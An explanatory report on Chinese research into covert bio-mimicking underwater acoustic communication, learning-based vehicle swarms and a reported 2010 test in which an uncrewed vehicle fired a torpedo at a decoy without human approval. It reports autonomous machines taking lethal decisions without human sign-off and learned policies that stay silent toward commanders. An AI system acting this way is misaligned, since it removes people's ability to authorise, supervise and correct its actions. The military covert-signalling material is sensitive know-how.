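At Tianjin University, Jiang Jiajia's group has worked mainly with whales. *Sperm whales inspire covert underwater communication* (Zhao, November 2018) reported on a method that imitates the whales' clicks. The university's own account, *Underwater Covert Communication*, describes selecting suitable clicks from recordings and arranging them to follow a real whale's patterns. It cites lake experiments and a test with a neural network that classifies sounds, but gives no range, data rate or error rate.

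That classifier test is hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained. A network trained only on real whales, ships and ordinary modems would probably label a replayed whale click as a whale, whatever the gaps between clicks. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development has also used machine learning to check its imitations. Ahn, Do and Kim (2022) report in *The Long-Range Biomimetic Covert Communication Method Mimicking Large Whale* that a machine-learning model recognised their synthetic calls as those of a real whale. Large whales call at low frequencies, which suit long-range communication.

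The Tianjin group has extended the disguise to active sonar, which finds objects by sending out a pulse and listening for the echo. In *Bio-Inspired Covert Active Sonar Strategy* (2018), Jiang, Wang and colleagues extracted 863 strong clicks from a sperm whale recording almost eight minutes long. They replaced two clicks in a natural sequence with two others from the recording that were better suited to measuring distance and speed. The remaining clicks served only as cover. If this worked at sea, a vehicle could measure the distance to a target without sending an obvious sonar pulse. A later paper by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, *A Basic Bio-Inspired Camouflage Communication*, describes a design that imitates killer whales to link groups of military vehicles, but they tested it only in simulation.

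### Would an interceptor notice?

The loudspeaker may expose an imitation. Casari and colleagues, working in Italy, Britain and Israel, played recordings of five marine mammals through underwater loudspeakers and compared the results with the originals. An animal's call contains abrupt, irregular changes, and an ordinary loudspeaker smooths them out because it cannot reproduce so wide a range of frequencies. Using a statistic that depends on how predictable a sound is, the team could separate copies from originals in simulation, in a lake and in the Mediterranean. The killer whale call was the easiest to tell apart in all three tests, so a design based on killer whale calls may be especially easy to detect.

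They left clicks out because they consider them even harder to imitate than whistles. Harbin's pool modem and Tianjin's sperm whale method both depend on clicks.

The sea test made detection easier than it would be in a real encounter. The recorder hung 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker, and the team had the original recording for comparison. An interceptor several kilometres away would have no original, and the water would have distorted real and imitation calls alike before they arrived. The results show that replayed calls differ from real ones, but not that anyone could detect the difference at a useful range.

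Chinese researchers are also working on detecting these signals. *Recognition method for underwater communication signals that mimic dolphin whistles* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that identifies one type of imitation whistle. Jiang Jiajia is a co-author, so the Tianjin group is now publishing ways to detect the kind of signal it designs. *Automatic recognition of frequency-modulated bionic underwater acoustic communication signals mimicking dolphin whistles*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues at Harbin, does the same for another type. Its co-author Liu Songzuo helped to develop the university's dolphin signals.

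A detector of this kind would have to cope with many real animals. Jiang and colleagues report that sperm whales usually click every 0.5 to 1 second, so one whale can produce 3,600 to 7,200 clicks an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged one click in a thousand would raise about four to seven false alarms an hour for each whale in range.

The interceptor could also check whether the animal belongs there, regardless of sound quality. Qiao and colleagues recommend using local dolphin calls, and calls that fit the season, which implies that the wrong ones might stand out. Jiang and colleagues argue that sperm whale calls suit any open sea because the whales live in all of them. But sperm whales feed in deep water, so hearing one in the shallow Yellow Sea would be unusual, and hearing one regularly would be suspicious. Dolphins tend to live in groups, so a lone animal that calls on schedule might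 attract attention even in the right waters.

Repetition is another clue. Qiao and colleagues kept only five recorded clicks for the pool test because the receiver had to tell them apart. A 32-byte report at six bits per gap needs 43 gaps, so each click would recur eight or nine times. Jiang and colleagues note that every click in a real sperm whale's sequence has a different shape. A larger library would reduce the repetition but make the clicks harder for the receiver to tell apart.

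These disguises would probably get past a system that discards anything resembling a whale, but the published tests give much less reason to expect them to fool an opponent looking for imitations.

### Simulated vehicles that learn when to transmit

A vehicle can also reduce its exposure by transmitting less often. A team led from Northwestern Polytechnical University has published three simulation-only studies in which groups of vehicles learn when and how loudly to transmit. The studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score.

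In *Cooperative Target Detection with AUVs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulate a central vehicle that receives a search area from shore and chooses which of five others to send. Each chosen vehicle sets its speed and transmitting power every two seconds. An opponent's receiver listens from a fixed position in the same 200-metre box of water. Tightening the secrecy requirement reduced efficiency, which the researchers attribute to weaker signals, longer detours around the listener and sometimes smaller teams.

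The second study, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection*, measures that cost with six vehicles in a similar box. Its secrecy rule is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln(1+\gamma)-\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)\le 2\varepsilon^2$$

Here γ is the power of the vehicles' signals at the listener divided by the power of the noise, and ε sets how strict the rule is. The left side measures how much the transmissions change what the listener receives. If the rule holds, the listener's chance of a false alarm plus its chance of missing a real transmission is at least 1 − ε, compared with 1 for guessing. With ε at 0.05, a listener that accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time can detect at most 10 per cent of transmissions.

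Efficiency here means the share of the area searched divided by the time taken in seconds. With little or no secrecy it was about 0.0085, equivalent to searching the whole area in roughly two minutes. It fell by 12 per cent to 0.0075 at an ε of 0.05, and to 0.0034 at 0.02. Solving the rule for γ shows that a change of only about 4 decibels caused that second drop. The signal at the listener may be about 16 per cent as strong as the noise at an ε of 0.05, and about 6 per cent at 0.02. Below that level, the central vehicle's commands and the other vehicles' reports often failed to arrive.

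Some details of the setup make the numbers hard to apply at sea. Each vehicle knows its distance from the listener, which would rarely be true of a real one. The rule also applies separately to each two-second step. If the vehicles transmitted at the limit for 100 steps and a listener combined them, the guaranteed total error would fall from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Both 2025 papers list a bandwidth of 10 megahertz at a frequency of 30 kHz, which is physically impossible, and their printed formula for travel time divides the speed of sound by the distance instead of the distance by the speed of sound. These may be misprints, but if the simulations used them, the data rates were about a thousand times too high. The sharp drop in efficiency is plausible, but the point at which it occurs is not reliable.

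The third study models communication more realistically. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates four vehicles chasing a moving target through a volume 1 km by 1 km and 200 metres deep, with a hidden listener nearby. The vehicles use only passive sonar, which gives the target's direction but not its distance, so they need to share bearings from different places to locate it. Messages take time to travel, can collide with one another and may arrive unreadable.

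At each step, every vehicle decides whether to transmit and at what power. The score for a message increases with how much it helps the other vehicles and decreases with the resources and risk involved in sending it. The team compared this method with vehicles that never transmitted, vehicles that transmitted at every step, and IC3Net, an earlier method that learns when to send but uses a fixed power. Efficiency was the share of targets caught divided by the number of steps taken.

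The silent vehicles did worst. Those that transmitted constantly did better, but their messages interfered with one another. The new method did best of the four, scoring about 0.012, roughly 20 per cent above IC3Net. At that score, a capture would take about 83 steps if every chase succeeded. The vehicles transmitted more when they were unsure where the target was, and less once they had located it. The team leaves to future work the problem of impostors, which could send false messages to mislead the group.

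### Silence by choice

Secrecy limits contact as well as physics does, since a vehicle may stay silent to avoid detection even when its modem works and its commander is in range. A navy can choose how much risk of detection to accept in order to hear from its vehicle, but it has no such choice when a signal won't carry through 50 km of noisy water.

Listening makes no sound, so a vehicle can receive an order to stop without revealing itself, although the transmitter may give away its own position. Acknowledging the order would expose the vehicle, so the commander may never learn whether the order arrived.

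Asking for permission to attack is the hardest case because the vehicle would have to transmit near its target, when being heard would do it the most harm. A disguised 32-byte request would take about nine seconds to send at the rate Harbin reached in its pool. The longest range among these sea trials is 5.5 km, so a commander 50 km away would need a relay much closer to the vehicle.

In the 2026 simulation, the vehicles send messages only to one another. Their score depends on the chase, with deductions for sending messages and for the risk of being heard, and they get no credit for keeping a person informed. If a navy trained real vehicles this way, their software would also decide when to transmit, and reports to a commander would become rare unless the designers rewarded reporting.

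## Coordinating groups of vehicles over slow acoustic links

Vehicles that work as a group have to exchange messages, and the time this takes limits how closely they can cooperate, even when no opponent is listening. Suppose five vehicles, none more than 2 km from any other, take turns to report their positions and what they have detected. At 1 kbit/s, a 256-bit report takes about 0.26 seconds to send and up to 1.33 seconds to travel, so a turn lasts about 1.6 seconds and a full round about 8 seconds. With twenty vehicles, a round takes about 32 seconds. A target moving at 5 metres per second covers 40 metres in the 8-second round and 160 metres in the 32-second round.

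Most of each turn is the signal's travel time, so moving the vehicles closer together helps more than using a faster modem. When they stay within 500 metres of each other, a round takes about 3 seconds, but a group that close together searches less water.

Lost messages make the information even older. In the Submarine Academy's glider trial, about one message in five failed at ranges up to 3 km. If failures at that rate are independent, a vehicle in a group of five receives all four reports from the others in only 41 per cent of rounds. In a group of twenty, it receives all nineteen in about 1 per cent. Each vehicle therefore acts on slightly different information. Xu and colleagues conclude that underwater coordination has to work with late and partial updates.

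### Following a leader

The simplest way to save time is to let only one vehicle transmit. The leader broadcasts its position, course and speed, and each follower steers for a fixed place relative to it, such as 200 metres behind and to the left. Because the leader doesn't have to wait its turn, it can send a new report every quarter of a second. Each report still reaches a follower 2 km away 1.3 seconds late. Extra followers add no traffic because they only listen.

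Followers that only listen cannot report that they have found a target, lost the leader or drifted towards each other. If they are allowed to reply, they must queue to transmit again. Yan and Guan call it centralised control when the leader collects every reply and sends back orders, and they warn that one failure can paralyse such a group. Under distributed control, each vehicle instead decides from its own measurements and its neighbours' messages. According to their review, distributed groups tolerate failures better and respond faster, but need more computing and communication.

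### Allowing for old information

A follower that reacts strongly to an old position will overshoot. The simplest model of this is

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-d)$$

Here e is the follower's distance from its proper place, d is the age of the information it acts on, and k sets how strongly it corrects. At k = 0.1 per second, a follower 10 metres out of place moves back at 1 metre per second.

If k times d exceeds about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last and the formation breaks up. With information 8 seconds old, that happens once k passes 0.2 per second. For the formation to settle without overshoot, k has to stay below about 0.046, so a follower 10 metres out of place corrects at less than half a metre per second. With the leader's broadcasts, which are 1.3 seconds old, k could be six times as high.

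A time stamp on each message lets the follower correct for the message's age by moving the sender's reported position forward by the sender's speed multiplied by that age. For a sender travelling at 2 metres per second and a report 8 seconds old, this corrects an error of 16 metres. But if the sender turned 90 degrees just after transmitting, the corrected position is wrong by about 23 metres, which is worse than making no correction.

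Yan and Guan point out that the delay varies because the speed of sound changes with temperature and salinity, the equipment takes time to process a signal, and the measurement of time differences has errors. One control law in their review steers the leader towards a target point using the leader's position from a moment earlier, while the followers hold set positions relative to their neighbours. As printed, the law includes the delay only for the leader. It treats the neighbours' positions as current, although those are the ones that would arrive late over an acoustic link.

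### Sending only what has changed

Vehicles can also save time by transmitting only when they have something new to report, which engineers call event-triggered control. Each vehicle works out where the others expect it to be, usually by extending its last reported course and speed, and stays silent while that prediction is close enough to its actual position.

If the vehicles accept an error of 10 metres and an unexpected current pushes each of them off its predicted track at 0.1 metres per second, each needs to transmit once every 100 seconds. At 1.6 seconds per message, twenty vehicles would occupy the channel for about a third of the time. Yan and Guan describe an event-triggered method for vehicles that have to change formation and avoid obstacles in three dimensions.

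Event triggering works worst when the group most needs to communicate. If the target suddenly turns, several vehicles may detect the change and transmit at the same moment, so their messages collide. Silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a vehicle is where the others expect it to be or that it has sunk. Occasional messages confirming that the vehicle is still working solve that problem, but they offset some of the reduction in traffic.

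### Predicting the others

A vehicle's messages stay useful for longer if they include its planned route as well as its position. Each point on the route needs about 32 bits: 12 for each horizontal coordinate, to the nearest metre within a 4 km square, and 8 for depth. A 256-bit message can hold seven points, with 32 bits left for the sender's identity and the time. If the points are 10 seconds apart, the message covers 70 seconds, which is more than two rounds of transmissions in a twenty-vehicle network.

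The other vehicles can then plan around where the sender is going to be. One way to do this is model predictive control, in which a vehicle calculates its best route some distance ahead, follows only the first part, and then recalculates with newer information. Yan and Guan describe planners of this kind for surface and underwater vehicles. These planners work well while every vehicle keeps to the plan, but a new contact makes all the shared plans out of date at once.

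Vehicles can settle some of their cooperation before launch and need no messages for it. Yan and Guan describe a mathematical analysis of how a surface vessel and an underwater vehicle should search together. They should move in parallel straight lines, overlap as little as possible, and keep a relative angle of

$$\alpha = \arcsin\left(\frac{h}{D}\right)$$

where h is the target's depth and D is the distance between the two craft. If α is the angle below the horizontal, this simply puts the underwater vehicle at the target's depth. Two craft can follow that rule for hours in silence, but only if someone has a good idea of how deep the target is.

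### Training together, acting apart

Several Chinese groups now use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which simulated vehicles learn to cooperate by trial and error, instead of writing the rules by hand. During training, a program called the critic receives full information, including every vehicle's position, and estimates how good each action was. Each vehicle's own program, the actor, receives only what that vehicle could sense or hear. Only training requires the critic, so in principle the actors can go to sea without it. The vehicles then cooperate mainly through behaviour fixed during training.

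In *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026), Zhu, Han and colleagues simulate four vehicles that must stay about 15 metres from one moving target. Each vehicle classifies its situation as searching, approaching, tracking steadily or having lost the target. It also keeps a short summary of its neighbours, including how many are in contact, how good the links are and how well the neighbours are tracking. A vehicle that is tracking better than its neighbours, and has a good enough view of the target, becomes the primary tracker. No leader assigns that role, and it can pass from one vehicle to another.

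The method beat six standard learning methods. In the hardest version of the main test, the target moved faster, the vehicles started farther away, and sensing and communication were poorer. Vehicles trained with the new method finished on average 13 metres from the target and never lost it, while those trained with the next-best method, MAPPO, finished 221 metres away and lost it 12 per cent of the time.

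The researchers also give a formula for the quality q of the link between two vehicles:

$$q = e^{-\alpha r}\,(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

r is the distance between the vehicles, p is the probability of losing a message, Δt is the age of the information, and α and τ set how quickly quality falls with distance and age. These terms cover the right problems, but the list of simulation settings gives no value for p, Δt, α or τ. A low q only marks information as less useful and does not by itself make a vehicle act on a position that is several seconds out of date.

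The team's own stress tests suggest that the link hardly mattered. When the researchers degraded communication, vehicles trained with MAPPO still finished 185 metres from the target, and only their score fell. The other five standard methods also kept exactly the same distances, and all six did so again when the researchers shortened the sensors' range. The new method stayed at 13 metres in both tests. The simulator probably kept giving each vehicle the target's relative position regardless of the sensors and links, so these results provide little evidence about how well the new method would cope with a bad acoustic link.

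The printed settings are also inconsistent. The vehicles start at least 250 metres from the target, and each run lasts 50 seconds (500 steps of 0.1 seconds). At the listed top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle could travel only 75 metres in that time, yet the vehicles end up within about 13 metres of the target. Some of the units may be wrong, or the simulator may rescale them. Either way, the distances are not a reliable guide to a real chase.

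It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from cooperation. The team added its changes to MAPPO in stages. The vehicles were 208 metres from the target with simpler steering commands, and 215 metres away with the extra information about the situation. The complete version, which also changed how the program scored behaviour, brought the distance down to 14 metres, so the new scoring may account for much of the gain.

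The researchers then ran the method with up to 20 vehicles over a real seabed map of an area off south-eastern Taiwan. They show the vehicles' tracks from these runs in pictures but give no measurements. They leave realistic acoustic channels and tests at sea to future work.

### More vehicles, more targets

In *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc network-based Target Tracking*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a larger task, in which four to ten vehicles follow two or three targets moving at constant speed. Three of the researchers also worked on the four-vehicle study. Their method uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into an action. Some of these steps also shift the action toward a higher score from the critic.

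The team compared it with seven other methods, two of them designed for underwater vehicles. With an allowed error of 800 metres, its tracking accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the best of the others in every case.

| Vehicles | Targets | Accuracy of the new method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 74.6% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 72.7% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 77.4% | 67.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 61.5% | 49.4% |

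Accuracy fell by 16 points when the group grew from eight vehicles to ten against the same number of targets. The researchers link the competing methods' slower learning in larger groups to the growing number of interactions between vehicles, and their own method may have the same problem.

At sea, a larger group would also need longer rounds of messages. The researchers say they added acoustic limits to their simulator, but their table of settings contains no delay, loss rate or data rate. They list a controller that explicitly accounts for unstable acoustic links as future work.

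With realistic delays, each simulated run would end before every vehicle had reported once. The vehicles start in a ring 3.5 to 5 km from the target, so two on opposite sides are at least 7 km apart. By a rough calculation, ten vehicles taking turns over that distance at 1 kbit/s would need about 49 seconds for one round, but a run lasts 400 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 40 seconds. The settings also have the same problem with speed as the four-vehicle study, since a vehicle would have to travel at more than 90 metres per second to get from 4.5 km away to within 800 metres of a stationary target in 40 seconds.

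The design also relies on vehicles uploading their experience so that a training program can keep improving their behaviour during the mission. Recording one vehicle's position, velocity and action ten times a second, as nine 32-bit numbers each time, produces about 2.9 kbit/s, almost three times the capacity of the 1 kbit/s link.

Simulations can include the acoustics. The Northwestern Polytechnical study, in which four vehicles learn when to stay silent, modeled delays and message collisions, which a simple score based on distance cannot reproduce.

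### 116 vehicles in a swimming pool

The largest Chinese group shown in water was 116 small vehicles moving at once, with which Northwestern Polytechnical University and a Xi'an company set a Guinness World Record on 29 August 2026. The demonstration had little to do with acoustic networking. Ma Danni (2026), in *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* ("116 autonomous underwater vehicles sailing at the same time set a new Guinness World Record"), reports that it took place in the university's outdoor swimming pool. The vehicles covered more than 500 metres in just over 34 minutes, about a quarter of a metre per second.

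The TH-618 vehicle is 61.5 cm long, weighs 5.14 kg and uses ordinary smartphone hardware. Each one used a camera to keep its place in the formation and followed a preset route, according to Feng (2026) in *西北工业大学116艘水下自主航行器实现同步编队航行 创吉尼斯世界纪录* ("116 autonomous underwater vehicles from Northwestern Polytechnical University sail in formation and set a Guinness World Record"). No person steered the vehicles, and each could detect a disturbance or a light collision and return to its track. The news reports mention no acoustic link between the vehicles.

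The display was therefore partly pre-programmed, with people choosing the route beforehand and the vehicles correcting their own errors along the way. The pool was only 20 metres wide, according to Antipov (2026) in *116 дронов одним роем* ("116 drones in one swarm"), so those corrections were necessary. Feng gives the navigation error as up to 5 per cent, which would be up to 25 metres over 500 metres if it is a share of the distance travelled.

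Acoustic messaging would have been too slow for this formation. Sound's travel time is negligible in a pool 50 metres long, but 116 vehicles sending 256 bits each at 1 kbit/s would still need more than 30 seconds for all of them to transmit once. In that time each vehicle would move about 8 metres, while the average spacing would be only about 3 metres if all of them swam at the same depth. With a camera, each vehicle can get an up-to-date view of its neighbours without waiting for others to transmit.

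That solution depends on clear water and short distances. In coastal water with an attenuation coefficient of 0.4 per metre, 10 metres of water removes about 98 per cent of the light coming straight from an object to the camera. Antipov notes that the pool also had no currents, waves or great depth, and that the result doesn't show how the group would perform in the open sea. The record counts vehicles moving at the same time and does not require them to share information, divide up a task or respond to a target.

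### Groups at sea

Chinese vehicle groups have also worked in the sea, mostly to collect ocean data. The Explorer 100 vehicles in Daya Bay used an acoustic network, but the published accounts don't report how well it performed. Each of the 62 Sea Wing gliders that studied typhoons in 2024 could contact shore by satellite when it surfaced. Operators on land can therefore direct a group of gliders to cover an area together without the gliders exchanging messages under water.

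Yan and Guan list several trials that combined different types of craft. In June 2018 the Shenyang Institute of Automation ran what they call China's first joint air and sea observation trial, off Dalian. In September 2020 a team led by the oceanographer Chen Dake demonstrated a system of air, surface and underwater vehicles off Zhuhai. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Nezha IV, tested off Hainan in May 2022, can both fly and dive, but that test involved only one vehicle. Yan and Guan do not give delays, loss rates or tracking results for any of these trials.

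| Group | Setting | Vehicles | How they shared information | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | simulation | 4 | link quality formula, no delay or loss values | stay near one moving target |
| Ma and colleagues | simulation | 4 to 10 | acoustic limits, no values given | follow two or three targets |
| TH-618 record | outdoor pool | 116 | cameras; no acoustic link reported | hold formation on a preset route |
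| Explorer 100 | shallow bay | not given | acoustic network | map cold water and an eddy |
| Sea Wing gliders, 2024 | South China Sea | 62 | satellite, at the surface | measure the sea during typhoons |

Groups of vehicles have kept formation and taken measurements together in real water. In published Chinese work, the harder task of chasing a moving target while submerged and coordinating by sound has only been simulated. The navy may have tested more than it has published. But *Underwater Cooperative Target Tracking Using Maritime Cross-Domain Swarms* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lists large gaps in the field, namely inadequate sensing, immature coordination between air, surface and underwater craft, and difficulty adapting to different conditions at sea.

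### How decisions move to each vehicle

A leader can make a decision for the group only if the situation changes more slowly than the leader can receive reports and reply. For five vehicles within 2 km, one round of reports and one broadcast order take about 10 seconds. That is easily fast enough for dividing a search area into sectors, since the division may hold for hours, and probably fast enough for choosing which vehicle follows which target. It is too slow for avoiding collisions, because two vehicles 20 metres apart, each moving toward the other at 2 metres per second, will meet in 5 seconds.

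With twenty vehicles, the same exchange takes more than 33 seconds, and longer if the group spreads out or loses messages. As the exchange slows, the leader has to leave more decisions to the individual vehicles.

Chinese designs divide the work among a surface vessel, underwater coordinators and individual vehicles. *Multi-AUV Cooperative Target Tracking Based on Supervised Diffusion-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a surface vessel that receives the mission by satellite and splits it up by region. Underwater coordinators then divide each region's task among their vehicles according to what each can do, and each vehicle chooses its own movements. If the link between a coordinator and its vehicles fails, the vehicles either keep to their last task or choose a new one themselves.

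Vehicles can also divide tasks among themselves by auction, a method Yan and Guan describe for uncrewed craft in general. Each vehicle announces how efficiently it could do a task, and the best bid wins. A single auction among twenty vehicles would take a full 32-second round over the acoustic link. If one bid gets lost, two vehicles may both act as the winner. Yan and Guan warn more generally that bottom-up plans can conflict because no vehicle has the whole picture, while central planning is slow and hard to compute.

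The same could happen with the primary tracker role in the four-vehicle simulation, which depends on each vehicle comparing itself with its neighbours. If their information differs, two vehicles may take the role, or none may. This would waste some time in a survey, but if an armed group tied the decision to attack to such a role, two vehicles might attack the same target.

Slow links force vehicles in a group to steer themselves, just as they do a single vehicle, but they don't require the vehicles to choose their own targets. A navy could give each vehicle a fixed sector before launch, keep the group small and close together, or have every vehicle stop when it loses contact with the leader. These choices make the group less able to respond to surprises but leave more of the decisions to the people who planned the mission.

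Moving decisions from a leader to its followers also reduces human control if the leader is a crewed ship, because people no longer make those decisions. If the leader is an uncrewed vehicle, people had already delegated the decisions, and the change only spreads them among more machines. Spreading them makes it harder to reconstruct afterwards why the group acted as it did, since each vehicle acted on different information.

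Stopping a group takes much less communication than supervising it. One broadcast reaches every vehicle within 2 km in 1.6 seconds, whether there are five or twenty, but confirming that they have all received it takes another full round of communication.

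## The reported 2010 test of a vehicle that fired on its own

Unlike the Chinese vehicles described so far, one reportedly fired a weapon in 2010, at a decoy and without anyone approving the shot. Stephen Chen described the test in a July 2021 South China Morning Post article, *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*. He drew on a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University, which DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021) dates to 2 July 2021.

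The researchers put the vehicle into the sea off Fujian province, in or near the Taiwan Strait. Chen inferred the location from partial coordinates on a map in the paper. The vehicle followed a preset route about 10 metres below the surface. The researchers had also placed a decoy that could reproduce a submarine's noise. When the vehicle detected that noise on sonar, it switched to what Chen calls combat mode and fired an unarmed torpedo, which hit the decoy.

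Chen, quoted in *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* on the American defence site The War Zone (TWZ), said the vehicle circled in a hexagonal pattern between detection and firing. It pointed its sonar at various sources of sound while software tried to filter out the background noise and identify the target.

The hexagon probably helped the vehicle work out the distance to the decoy, since a single vehicle with passive sonar has to take bearings from several places. If each side of the hexagon were 200 metres long, opposite corners would be 400 metres apart, and the bearing to a decoy 2 km away would change by about 11 degrees between them. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle would complete the circuit in ten minutes. That is fast enough for a stationary decoy, but a submarine moving at 5 metres per second would travel 3 km in that time. The published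 accounts don't give the size of the hexagon or the decoy's speed, if it moved at all.

Liang and colleagues called the test China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment". Chen reports that the military funded the project, which began in the early 1990s, and that the paper partially declassified it. He also relays claims that the vehicles can now coordinate as a fleet and attack one target from several positions at once, and that a version could lie on the seabed until a war began. But the same article says that the vehicles mostly work alone and that group patrols still require better technology. Both can be true only if the fleet attacks are a design goal or something the researchers have tried in trials. According to CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*, China's autonomous undersea vehicles are still mostly early-stage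 experiments and prototypes.

### The missing crew and the weak link

Liang wrote that on an ordinary submarine, computers help to identify and track targets, but sonar operators adjust the equipment as conditions change and use their eyes and ears for important judgements, such as whether a vessel is friendly. The captain makes the final decision. On a vehicle with nobody aboard, he argued, every subsystem, from those that collect information to those that detect and assess targets, "must have completely independent decision-making capabilities". He added that some traditional submarine technology is therefore useless on such a vehicle.

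The passages Chen quotes from Liang concern the lack of a crew and do not mention communication. Having no crew and having poor communication are different problems, although they are easy to confuse. A crewed submarine can be out of contact for weeks and still have a captain who decides whether to fire. An aerial drone has nobody aboard, but its pilot can decide from the ground. Software has to make the decision only when there is no crew aboard and the link is too poor for someone elsewhere to make it.

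Whether the link is too poor depends on the job. Adjusting the sonar by ear would take a lot of data. Sound at frequencies up to 1 kHz, recorded from one direction at 8 bits per sample, takes 16 kbit/s. That is 20 times what an 800 bit/s link can carry, so a minute of sound would take 20 minutes to send over 50 km. Liang's argument is therefore strong for tuning the sonar, which the vehicle probably has to do itself. It is weaker for identifying the target, because an operator could still wait some minutes for a short recording.

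Liang's case is weakest for the captain's decision to fire, because a yes or no takes almost no data. At 50 km, sending a 32-byte contact report and receiving a short reply takes a little over a minute. A submarine moving at 5 metres per second would travel about 340 metres while the vehicle waited. It would move much farther during the torpedo's run, since a torpedo at 20 metres per second needs more than four minutes to cover 5 km. The vehicle would have to make noise to ask, and the answer might never come. Those are good military reasons not to ask, but a navy could weigh them and still require the vehicle to do so.

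Communication was less of an obstacle than usual in the 2010 test because the vehicle was only 10 metres deep. Very low frequency radio could reach it there, and a float on a short cable could have given it a two-way satellite link. The researchers may have wanted to prove a system meant for deeper water, where neither method would work as well. Even so, a patrol at 10 metres did not require them to leave people out of the decision to fire.

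An earlier report in the same newspaper described a planned class of large robotic submarines, which China hoped to deploy by 2021. According to Warrior Maven's *China's Navy Could Soon Have a New Weapon to Kill Navy Submarines*, those vessels would also sail without a crew, but an officer would have to approve any attack, at least at first. Chinese naval writers have since gone further toward automating the decision to attack, including Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) of the Navy Submarine Academy in *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking*.

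### Did the test happen as reported?

TRT World's *China declassifies underwater drone designed to blast submarines* (2021) and DroneDJ both repeated the story within days, but neither adds independent evidence. TRT World credits the *South China Morning Post*, and the sentence DroneDJ quotes from the paper also appears in Chen's article.

David Hambling, a technology journalist who wrote about the report in *Forbes*, raised the most detailed doubts, which TWZ relays. He thought it unlikely that a university would handle a weapon, even an unarmed one, in early development tests, and suggested the torpedo launch may have been entirely simulated. He also pointed out that the journal's website did not list the paper, so nobody could compare Chen's account with the original. He added that the newspaper had reported on extraordinary Chinese weapons that never materialised, including a weather-modifying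 radar and a laser assault rifle.

TWZ had its own doubts. Chen's article does not explain how the vehicle classified what it heard, what powered it or how well it performed. It also omits the torpedo's size, which would help indicate the size of the vehicle. A full-size torpedo would need a large vehicle, and outside observers first identified China's large HSU-001 only in 2019, nine years after the reported test. A smaller vehicle could have carried a small torpedo.

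The best answer to Hambling's first objection is that the university began in 1953 as the PLA Military Engineering Institute and has kept close ties to the armed forces. Since the military reportedly paid for the project, a navy unit could have supplied and loaded the torpedo while Liang's team handled the sonar and the software.

TWZ's reply about the missing paper is less convincing. TWZ suggests that the journal might not list a classified study, but by Chen's account, publication in the journal partly declassified it. A delay in updating the website would explain the paper's absence in July 2021 better than secrecy does, but not why the paper still seems untraceable in both Chinese and English. Other papers from the journal are easy to find, such as *Advances and trends of underwater acoustic communication technology* (Tong, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a review of links between different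 kinds of uncrewed vehicle.

The newspaper's record is mixed. TWZ's "China's Nuclear Powered Super Long-Range Torpedo Concept Fits Concerning Pattern" describes a later story, about a nuclear-powered torpedo, in which the newspaper again gave no link and searches for the Chinese paper failed. But Chen's reports on the giant low-frequency antenna in central China sounded just as improbable, and the station's engineers have described it in a paper. TWZ allows that the armed vehicle may have had some basis in research without being real hardware.

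The technology was within a navy's reach in 2010. The Mk 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, could already fire a torpedo at a submarine-like sound without human approval. The American Hammerhead mine, still in development when TWZ wrote about it, reuses CAPTOR parts and works in much the same way. It is meant to wait for months, detect a target by sonar and release a torpedo at it. Liang's vehicle would add the ability to patrol and to move around a contact while classifying it.

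Launching a torpedo from an uncrewed submersible was still hard enough to make news on 13 September 2026, when the American and British navies fired one from the Royal Navy's Excalibur in Scotland. *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.* (Trevithick, 2026) reported the launch as a first. Excalibur is 12 metres long and the torpedo weighed 1.7 tonnes, according to *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026). The torpedo was inert, and the trial was mainly meant to prove the connection between weapon and vehicle, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). If the Chinese report is accurate, Liang's team had solved that problem sixteen years earlier and the navy kept it quiet for eleven of those years. That is possible, particularly with a smaller torpedo, but the sixteen-year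 gap makes Hambling's suggestion of a simulated launch look more reasonable.

It seems likely that a vehicle detected and classified a decoy by itself in a sea trial, but it is much less certain that the vehicle fired a real torpedo.

### What Harbin has published since

Liang's known specialism, underwater acoustics, fits the first half of the story better than the second. A paper by Ji, Liang and colleagues places him at the university's National Laboratory of Underwater Acoustic Technology, and Hambling found that he had worked on sonar for uncrewed vehicles. Hambling's example is more recent than the 2010 test but describes far less impressive capabilities. That could mean Chen's article was exaggerated, or that the better work stayed secret.

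Other researchers at the university have openly published work on parts of the same problem. In *Research on Passive Detection Technology of Underwater Target Tone*, Wang, Meng and colleagues propose a method for a vehicle's sonar array to follow a target's steady tones. An array listens in a chosen direction by combining the signals from several hydrophones, and the method automatically keeps that direction on the source, which is one of the adjustments a human operator might otherwise make. Zhang (2019), presenting the work, explained that tones are useful because they are strong, lose little energy as they travel and keep a stable phase.

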